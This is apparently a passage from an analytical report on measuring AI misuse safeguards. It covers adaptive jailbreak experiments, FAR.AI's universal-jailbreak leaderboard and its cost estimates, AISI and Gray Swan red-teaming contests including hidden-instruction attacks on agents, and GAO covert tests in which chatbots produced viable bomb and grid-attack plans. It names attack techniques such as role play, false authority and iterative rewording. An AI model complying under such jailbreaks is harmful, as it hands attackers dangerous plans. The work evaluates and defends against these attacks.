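*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) reports one such experiment, in which the attacker could keep trying. It tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set. In the fixed test, the researchers sent each HarmBench prompt once. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, acted as the attacker. It wrote its own prompt for each goal, read the reply and tried again, up to ten times.

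They ran both tests on each model without any added defence and then with three defences that leave the weights unchanged:

- A self-reminder adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests.
- Spotlighting puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat the marked text as data.
- The layered defence combines these two and adds a check on the output. The model rereads its own answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the answer harmful.

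The table gives attack success rates per goal.

| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

With ten attempts, an attacker succeeded on almost half of the goals against the layered defence on Qwen. Someone who saw only the fixed test would conclude that the attacker fails more than 90% of the time.

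On Qwen, the attack success rate roughly triples from the fixed test to the adaptive test, rising by a factor of between 2.2 and 4.6 depending on the defence. Bayoumi and colleagues describe this loosely when they say that the fixed test shows roughly three times more protection than the defences provide against ten attempts. If protection means the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defence prevents, the layered defence prevented 71% in the fixed test and 39% in the adaptive test, so the fixed test overstated its protection by a factor of just under two. On Llama, the same calculation gives 82% and 75%, so the fixed test hardly overstated the protection. The defence still helped a great deal on Llama, even though the attack success rate nearly tripled.

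The choice of test prompts can hide the problem. Before settling on HarmBench, Bayoumi and colleagues tried two other public sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The undefended models refused almost everything, and harmful requests succeeded only 0.7% of the time on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench. A tester who used only AdvBench would have given these models an almost perfect score. The researchers dropped both sets because there was almost nothing left for a defence to improve.

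The layered defence also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6%, and Llama's rose from 8.0% to 25.6%. These prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

Grader error is a concern here too. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect their comparisons because one classifier scored every answer. This is reasonable for comparing two defences that faced the same number of attempts. It is less convincing for comparing one attempt with ten, because each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm, and a single false alarm ended the attack and counted as a success. False alarms may account for some of the rise from 34.0% to 74.3%, though probably not most of it.

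### How much of the rise comes from repetition

An attacker with ten attempts gets more chances than a tester who asks once, and can also learn from the replies. To separate these two advantages, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen with a random sample of 100 goals and hid the replies from the attacking model, which learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Defence on Qwen, 100 goals | Successes with one fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
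|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

The attacker who could not see the replies achieved 37 of the 39 extra successes without a defence, and 30 of 37 against the layered defence. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample of 100 goals is too small to rule out a modest advantage from reading the replies. The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompt, within seven points in all eight combinations of model and defence. Most of the attacker's advantage therefore came from the later attempts, and very little from skill at wording the first one.

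Repetition could easily produce a rise of this size. By the repeated-attempt formula, if every request had a 34% chance of success on each try, ten tries would succeed on 98% of requests. The actual figure, 74.3%, is lower because some requests are much more resistant than others.

The attacker with hidden replies still wrote a new prompt each time, so the experiment measures repetition with rewording. A test of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, shows the effect of repetition without rewording. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs, but the share of requests they carried out at least once in five runs was almost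 double that, at 28.8%, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, carried out the request in 44.2% of runs, and carried out 68.3% of requests at least once.

These results suggest that developers could improve intended-use tests without hiring an expert attacker. They could send each request several times in several wordings and count the requests that got at least one harmful answer. Even the full adaptive attack took Bayoumi and colleagues only about four minutes per goal on one consumer graphics card.

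Learning from replies may still matter, because the attacker here was a small model that saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. A stronger attacker may make better use of what it reads. Successful attacks were also specific to their target. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. A fixed list of known attacks, like the one in the MLCommons benchmark, may therefore miss many of the attacks someone could find by working on a single model.

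The success rates in these experiments do not apply to the leading closed models of late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are far below those for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Bayoumi and colleagues attacked, but they cover only one attempt.

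### An index that mixes plain and adversarial tests

Some public rankings now include an adversarial test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines the company's versions of four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether a model's refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

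Artificial Analysis pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects to avoid rewarding a model that refuses everything. The score averages the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

The testers used closed models through the developers' own services but ran open-weight models locally, without any safety filters. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters off. But a closed model may then rank higher on the index because of its filters, even if the model itself refuses no more reliably.

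The index is hard to use for judging protection against misuse, mainly because it combines everything into one number. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests asked plainly but gives way to jailbreaks could get the same score as one that resists jailbreaks but refuses too many harmless questions. The four public tests also aren't clearly separate from the one adversarial test. One of the four is a version of FORTRESS, and Scale Labs, which publishes the original, calculates its main risk score from adversarial prompts. A developer or buyer interested in misuse would need separate scores for plain requests and for attacks, as in the MLCommons benchmark. The index also covers only common attack techniques, though Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones later.

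### Whether plain tests can rank models

If attacks lowered every model's score by about the same amount, a plain test could still be useful for choosing between models, because it would rank them correctly even though the scores would be too high.

The MLCommons grades partly support this idea. Most of the 39 systems dropped one grade, which would preserve much of the order. But five systems rated Good on plain requests fell to Poor, while others rated Good fell less or not at all. Of the three rated Very Good, two fell to Good and one to Fair. A buyer who relied on the plain grade could not have predicted these differences.

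Bayoumi and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared defences on Llama. The self-reminder and spotlighting were practically tied in the fixed test, at 8.0% and 7.0%, but under the adaptive attack spotlighting failed almost twice as often, at 31.3% against 16.3%. The fixed test did not detect this large difference. Bayoumi and colleagues say it put the two defences in the wrong order, but its one-point difference could easily have been due to chance. On Qwen, the adaptive attack left the order unchanged.

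The best evidence for using plain tests to rank models comes from *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which compared fixed tests with freshly written prompts on 24 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The researchers' software wrote new harmful requests from records of real AI incidents, reworded some of them in eight ways, and chose 1,768 for the final test. The researchers then checked whether this test ranked the models in the same order as nine existing safety tests.

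They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that the tests agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Existing test or group of tests | Agreement with the new prompts (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|
| Seven refusal tests, individually | 0.185 to 0.658 |
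| Seven refusal tests, averaged | 0.670 |
| Two content-moderation tests, averaged | −0.121 |
| All nine, averaged | −0.016 |

The overall safety score did not predict how the models ranked on new prompts. Deniz and colleagues trace this to the two content-moderation tests, which check the model's output for offensive or harmful language, not whether the model refused. Models that refused the most tended to score badly on these tests, so including them in the average cancelled out the useful information from the refusal tests. The refusal tests alone predicted the ranking much better. Their τ of 0.670 means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about five out of six pairs of models.

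Some of the seven fixed refusal tests were adversarial. One uses prompts that people wrote while trying to break a model (Stanford AIMS, *Anthropic Red Team*). HELM Safety allows a purer comparison because its testers put HarmBench's requests to models directly, without the original's attack methods (Stanford AIMS, *HarmBench*). For the ten models that both tests covered, the ranking by HELM's HarmBench scores agreed with the ranking on the new prompts at τ = 0.644, so a plain test can predict fairly well how models will rank on unfamiliar prompts.

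The agreement's relevance to misuse depends on how adversarial the new prompts were. Some used simple tricks, such as a false claim that the model's safety limits were off, or a question about what a hypothetical person might do. Deniz and colleagues used three small models to guide the writing and a panel of other models to select prompts that separated strong models from weak ones, but every model in the final test received the same prompts, regardless of its answers. The new prompts are therefore much closer to those of AILuminate's knowledgeable persona than to those of an attacker who keeps adapting to one model until it complies. The agreement shows that refusals carry over from one set of wordings to another, but not whether the models would rank in the same order under a determined attack.

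Part of the agreement may exist because both tests measure a model's general tendency to refuse. Models that refused more of the new harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A model that refuses readily may or may not be hard to persuade to comply with a harmful request.

The safety scores in SSP-Bench are much less reliable than its ranking of models. Llama 3.3-70B scored 93.8% on the existing tests and 51.7% on the new ones, but the first figure includes the two content-moderation tests, and Deniz and colleagues deliberately chose new prompts on which models differed. When they scored the same answers from 20 models with a second grader, the average share of safe answers rose from 75% to 96%, while the ranking stayed nearly the same (τ = 0.865). Their tables also give inconsistent results for some models. Gemma-3-27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in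 the main ranking but 13.5% in the comparison of graders, where it drops from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

Plain refusal tests can therefore sort models roughly, and a model that does badly on one is a poor choice for anyone worried about misuse. They are much worse at ranking the top models. Most recent models score within a few points of one another on HELM Safety, yet leading models can differ greatly under attack. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and broke two of them for less than $300 each, but did not break the other two. Even a τ of 0.670 leaves about one pair of models in six in the wrong order, and that figure comes from attacks that never adapted to the model.

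## Organised attempts to break the safeguards

Organisers of adversarial tests usually record whether anyone breaks a model's safeguards and how much effort it takes. A safeguard that testers can break in ten minutes is much weaker than one that takes them ten weeks.

### How testers run an adversarial test

Most such tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose the threat model. An amateur with a free account will try different things from a well-funded group.
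2. Write the harmful goals. Each should ask for something that an attacker would want and that has little legitimate use. Otherwise the testers will count helpful answers to honest questions as failures.
3. Set the attacker's budget in attempts, money, computing time or hours of expert work.
4. Define success.
5. Search for attacks, either by working through a prepared list or by adapting to the model's replies.
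6. Grade the answers, and have people check a sample of the grades.
7. Report the effort as well as the successes, including effort that led nowhere.

The definition of success can change the result as much as the choice of model. The single-attempt rates on Gray Swan's tracker count any single break as a success, and for biological weapons they are 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Other testers count only universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to find. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains this stricter standard in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) by pointing out that a serious project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

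### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI used this stricter standard to compare the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes the method in unusual detail.

The imagined attacker has ordinary API access to each model and a set of known tricks, and wants a reusable jailbreak. FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that state no bad intent but ask for information with little or no legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half state the harmful purpose openly.

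FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from the blocks that tend to work. Every attack was a prepared message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up.

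FAR.AI tested in three rounds because trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals and all four models would have taken more than two million conversations. It first tried each attack on eight goals in a domain. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

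Three automatic graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the goal, and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that goal. The checklist is necessary because some models now give answers that sound helpful but leave out the dangerous part. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave gives the example of a model that answers a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. A grader that checked only for an agreeable opening would count that as a jailbreak.

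The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain. The second column gives the results for the same goals without any attack.

| Model | Goals with a harmful answer to a plain request (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
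| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems good at finding which domains are weak, but it is a poor guide to how easily a skilled person could exploit them.

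A newer version of a model is not always harder to break. FAR.AI had also tested Grok 4.3 and found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology. It found none in biology for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains it found about as many as in Grok 4.3, or more.

### The same goals as plain requests

For the results without an attack, FAR.AI sent each goal to each model ten times and counted the goal as achieved if at least one answer was harmful. The attack results used the same goals and graders, so the leaderboard also allows a paired comparison, with and without attacks, of leading closed models, which the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark did not cover.

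In response to plain requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one goal in 360, yet the attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol. Grok 4.5 had 448 universal jailbreaks, but it gave no harmful answer to plain requests for 96% of the goals in ten tries.

Grok also had the worst result on the plain requests, so they gave some sign of its weakness, but only through the technical goals. None of the four models gave a harmful answer to a plain request for any of the 180 goals with an openly harmful purpose. Testing Grok with only those requests would have produced 1,800 answers without a failure. Under attack, however, the openly malicious goals were barely harder to achieve than the technical ones, according to Cognitive Revolution.

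FAR.AI also recorded how many plain requests a filter blocked before the model produced anything. Anthropic's filter blocked 100% of those sent to Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so the plain test measured only the filter and not how the model would have answered. The filters on Gemini and Grok blocked most biological requests but far fewer in the other domains, and biology was the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. Testers can therefore learn more by recording which layer stopped each request than by only counting refusals. Block rates don't reliably predict whether a universal jailbreak will be found, though. OpenAI's filter blocked fewer than 3% of the plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there either.

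Gleave says biology is better protected because companies started with it and because the line between dangerous and legitimate questions is clearer than in chemistry, where the same manufacturing knowledge often serves both purposes.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's main measure of effort is the amount it spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's average was nearly five times as high mostly because FAR.AI found fewer jailbreaks for it, but partly because testing it cost more.

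An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who wants only one. This attacker takes the attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The survivors face a longer test of about 100 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that works on at least 75%. The expected cost is roughly

price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

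When most of the working attacks are variations on one idea, they are less spread out and harder to come across, so the correction raises the effort needed to find one. The next table shows the results.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
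| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The two methods can give very different estimates of the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. For Grok in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* by FAR.AI gives a cost of $24 based on average spending per jailbreak, whereas the modelled attacker would pay $206. Neither figure includes wages or the cost of building the toolkit. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

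The launch statement also claims more than the technical report. It says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How FAR.AI gets the $14,000 figure

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, the average cost of finding one can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead uses the rule of three to estimate that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such random attacks are universal jailbreaks. An attacker drawing from the same pool would therefore need at least 333 tries on average to find one. FAR.AI multiplies this number by the cost of testing each attack to get a lower bound of about $14,200 on the expected cost.

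This is a bound on the average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, someone who tried 333 of them would have a 63% chance of finding one. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the bound when they write that an attacker will have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists.

The "over $14,200" figure is also less precise than it looks. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, whether or not the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests. The formula should give different results, because prices differ between models and dropping an attack after eight requests is much cheaper than testing it on 100. The figure is safer to read as the limit of what this test could measure than as an estimate for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

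Most importantly, the bound covers only this pool of attacks. FAR.AI left out all adaptive methods because running one against each model and goal would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues write that such methods "can be particularly effective against the most robust targets", where static attacks stop making progress. The bound is therefore weakest for the two most robust models. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

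Grader errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automatic grades. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers, far too few to make a resistant model look vulnerable at the 75% threshold. But they missed 23.6% of harmful answers overall and a third of harmful answers in biology. If the misses in biology were random, an attack that worked on every biological goal would score about 67% on average and would reach 75% less than one time in ten. The errors can't be quite that evenly spread, since FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, its failure to find any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it appears.

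### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the effort needed to break safeguards by how long its own experts take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. No intended-use test could have predicted that, and it is the main reason to doubt that FAR.AI's two clean results would hold up under a more determined search.

The time needed to break the safeguards has risen sharply for some models. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first model's safeguards in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

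The "40-fold" comparison is imprecise. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent inventing it. But Davies says the attackers' methods improve whenever the defences do, so the same team was probably better prepared for the second model. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

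The time needed to break the safeguards ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours between companies, and it also varied within a single model. The team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. A report that a model is well protected in biology can therefore be accurate even if the model is easy to misuse for something else.

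Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters and extra training, more than to smarter models. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack. So a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to misuse.

Researchers disagree about whether safeguards will come to withstand dedicated attackers. In December 2025 Davies said that developers were still "a long way from cracking it". Gleave worked on such attacks for a decade, mostly convinced that nobody would solve the problem, but now thinks defenders have the advantage when someone wants long, detailed help with a clearly harmful project. Such an attack succeeds only if the model understands the request and keeps complying for thousands of words without any monitor detecting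 it. Gleave is more pessimistic about requests that also have legitimate uses, because a filter strict enough to stop them would also block honest users.

Cognitive Revolution reports that a determined expert now needs weeks to break the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. That would stop most people, but not a patient group with its own expert.

### Public contests

Gray Swan opens its tests to the public and pays prizes for successful attacks. Its first contest, in September 2024, tested chatbots. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants broke some open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

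Later contests have mostly been about agents. In the largest of 2025, contestants spent a month trying to make agents break the rules their operators had set. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, gives the totals. In another contest, contestants hid instructions in web pages, emails or files that an agent would read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results, which appear in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The table lists each contest's figures separately.

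| Contest | Models | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contest, 2025 | 22 | 1.8 million attacks | Over 60,000 successes, about 3% |
| Hidden-instructions contest | 13 | Over 250,000, by over 400 people | At least one success against every model |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | Not given | 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| Totals on Gray Swan's tracker | 26 | 5.7 million messages, by 4,508 people | 157,308 successes, 2.8%; 1,179 people succeeded |

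The last row may describe a contest other than the Hazard Hunt, or more than one contest. Gray Swan shows these totals just below the Hazard Hunt, but the number of models doesn't match.

Even so, the last row is the most useful because it gives success rates for both attempts and people. Only 2.8% of messages produced a break, but 26% of participants managed at least one. A company can use the first figure to estimate how many attacks its monitoring team will have to deal with, while the second figure gives the chance that a given person will break a model.

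The two figures together also show how much attackers differ. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, yet 74% of participants never did, though some of them probably gave up after a few messages. Those who did succeed averaged 133 breaks each. The success rate per message can therefore be low even when a small group of people can break models repeatedly.

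Contestants in the 2025 contest broke even the most resistant entry on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1.45% of chats, or 1,636 successful attacks. Andy Zou, one of the organisers, puts the overall rate at about one violation in every 25 chats and argues that tests with fixed attacks create a false sense of security (Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*).

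These contests are imperfect evidence about misuse. When someone hides instructions in a web page, an outsider attacks the user, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker. An agent could resist one kind of attack but not the other. But one result of the hidden-instructions contest probably matters for both. CAISI reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but that the reverse was not true. Testing with attacks developed on weak models will therefore tend to make strong models look safer than they are.

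The share of participants who succeed also depends on who takes part. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If the less skilled contestants leave, the share who succeed could rise even as the models become harder to break.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any use

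A jailbroken model may still produce a long, detailed answer that is wrong. If jailbreaks damage a model's reasoning, a high attack success rate would overstate the danger.

A jailbroken model may give worse answers, a loss of quality that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cognitive Revolution summarises two conflicting studies of it. A group at ETH Zurich trained a model to refuse mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to make it answer them. Mathematics stood in for harmful tasks because testers can check the answers safely. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. A later study by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer leading models. The later study is the better guide to current products, so the jailbreak tax is not reliable protection against misuse.

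FAR.AI's results are inconclusive because Timm and colleagues measured whether answers were specific, relevant and complete, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone cause harm. FAR.AI made the checklists from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer that repeated one of that model's mistakes could still score well. The people who checked the graders were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology.

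The objection therefore shows that 385 universal jailbreaks are not necessarily 385 ways of getting a working weapon design. Testers would have to measure uplift to support that claim. But the safeguards still failed, because they are meant to stop the model from attempting an answer at all. The objection also gives no reason to prefer intended-use tests, which usually don't check whether harmful answers are correct either.

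### What a failed attack shows

Neither a failed attack nor a list of refusals can prove that a model is safe. Gray Swan's *AI Red Teaming* acknowledges this and claims only that red teaming helps show how hard a system is to break.

That is still more than an intended-use test offers, provided the testers can show that their attacks work. Kaur suggested trying the same attacks on a model already known to be unsafe. The leaderboard includes a similar check, since the 1,500 attacks that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times. The clean results therefore can't be due to ineffective attacks, and they are good evidence that the first two models resist common static attacks better than the other two do.

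A more serious objection is that the result depends on the testers. Attacks on Grok made from the same building blocks succeeded 6.3% of the time when software combined them and 77% of the time when an experienced person did. A company could make its model look safer by hiring weak testers or stopping them early, and two companies' results may differ only because one hired better testers.

Giving every model's attackers the same budget removes part of this problem, but testers have to decide whether to measure that budget in attacks, money or hours. FAR.AI used the same 1,500 attacks on every model, which is easy to repeat but favours a company that has trained its model on public jailbreaks. Equal spending gives the attackers of an expensive model fewer tries. Equal hours of expert work come closest to what a determined attacker would do, because the expert can adapt to each model. However,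 the result then depends on the expert, who also learns from one model to the next. Testers could reduce the effect of that learning by using several experts and varying the order in which they attack the models.

The testers' skill and budget matter much less when interpreting a successful attack than a failed one. If a tester with a simple toolkit can break a model for $58, attackers with more skill and money can probably break it too, and a better tester would only make the result look worse. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers with no more skill, time or money than the testers had, so readers can't interpret it unless the testers publish all three. Even then, how much effort is enough remains a question for safety cases and regulators.

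## Covert tests of chatbots and records of real misuse

Professional red-teamers know far more about attacking models than most people who would misuse one. Investigators can get closer to real misuse by posing as ordinary customers without warning the companies. The companies also have direct evidence of misuse from monitoring their services, and they publish reports on some of the people they ban.

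### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to use commercial chatbots to plan attacks on American targets. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to study malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the tests.

After consulting experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They picked the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and assigned two at random to each scenario. The results identify the chatbots only by the letters A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which answers.

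Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, gives the procedure in more detail:

1. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI.
2. They sent prewritten prompts taken from academic studies and from two research bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and MITRE. These prompts failed on all four chatbots.
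3. They improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's replies.
4. They stopped once a chatbot had produced information that might be feasible. Otherwise they would have given up after 24 working hours.

All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. The two bomb plans each named a building, a date and a time, and the two grid plans named particular substations. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO's own summary confirms all of this but doesn't mention the published prompts or the false identities, so those details depend on Brinsa's account.

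If that account is right, the tests are a nearly perfect paired comparison, because the same investigators pursued the same goals on the same chatbots in both stages. If they had stopped after the published prompts, they would have reported no successes on the four chatbots, but they continued and succeeded on all four. Some of the published prompts may have been attacks rather than plain requests, since NIST and MITRE both catalogue attacks on AI systems. In that case, the first stage was partly a static attack, and its failure suggests that developers had already defended against those prompts.

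According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the experiment only once on each chatbot. Four tests are very few, but they still give a rough lower bound on the success rate, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If an investigator of this kind had the same chance p of succeeding on each chatbot, the chance of four successes would be p^4, which is 5% when p ≈ 47%. Success rates well below one half would therefore rarely produce four successes. But the result can't distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 100%, and it is almost no help in judging which chatbot is safest.

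Investigators who use false identities and pretend to know little about AI still know how to plan an investigation and judge an answer, and they have paid working hours to spend on it. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The tests most closely represent misuse by a patient, capable adult with an ordinary account and no specialist tools.

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure in July to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators tested earlier models, needed only one plan from each, and could change their approach after every reply.

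### How the investigators checked the plans

A long and confident answer can be useless, so the investigators checked the plans in the real world. They worked with experts, including a bomb squad commander and, according to Brinsa, a specialist from an association of electric companies, to decide which parts they could safely check. The investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews. Brinsa adds that they located suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested locations.

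This is much stronger evidence than a grader's verdict that an answer looks harmful, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

The checks were limited, though, because the investigators didn't build a device and, for reasons of safety and time, couldn't verify every step. Their visits also turned up mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions one plan with roads in the wrong place and another site where high walls would have hidden the targets. An attacker could also find such errors by visiting, but that would take time and the attacker might be noticed.

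As Brinsa explains it, "viable" means only that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, though traffic, weather or the police might still prevent the attack from succeeding.

The tests don't measure uplift either. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but the four tests had no comparison group trying to make the same plans with only a search engine.

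### Three bad answers in 325

OpenAI counted the answers differently. According to Brinsa, the company's letter to the investigators says it reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found three that fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99% of the answers were acceptable, yet the investigators obtained information they judged sufficient for an attack.

Both results can be correct, for either of two reasons.

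First, even rare failures can matter. Three bad answers in 325 is a failure rate of only about 0.9%, but an attacker may need just one if it supplies the step that earlier answers left out.

Second, acceptable answers can combine into something unacceptable. AILuminate's standard, for example, forbids an answer that assembles available facts into a plan for a crime. But if the user assembles the facts, every answer may meet the standard. The chatbot might describe a public building in one answer, list the events there in another and explain some chemistry in a third.

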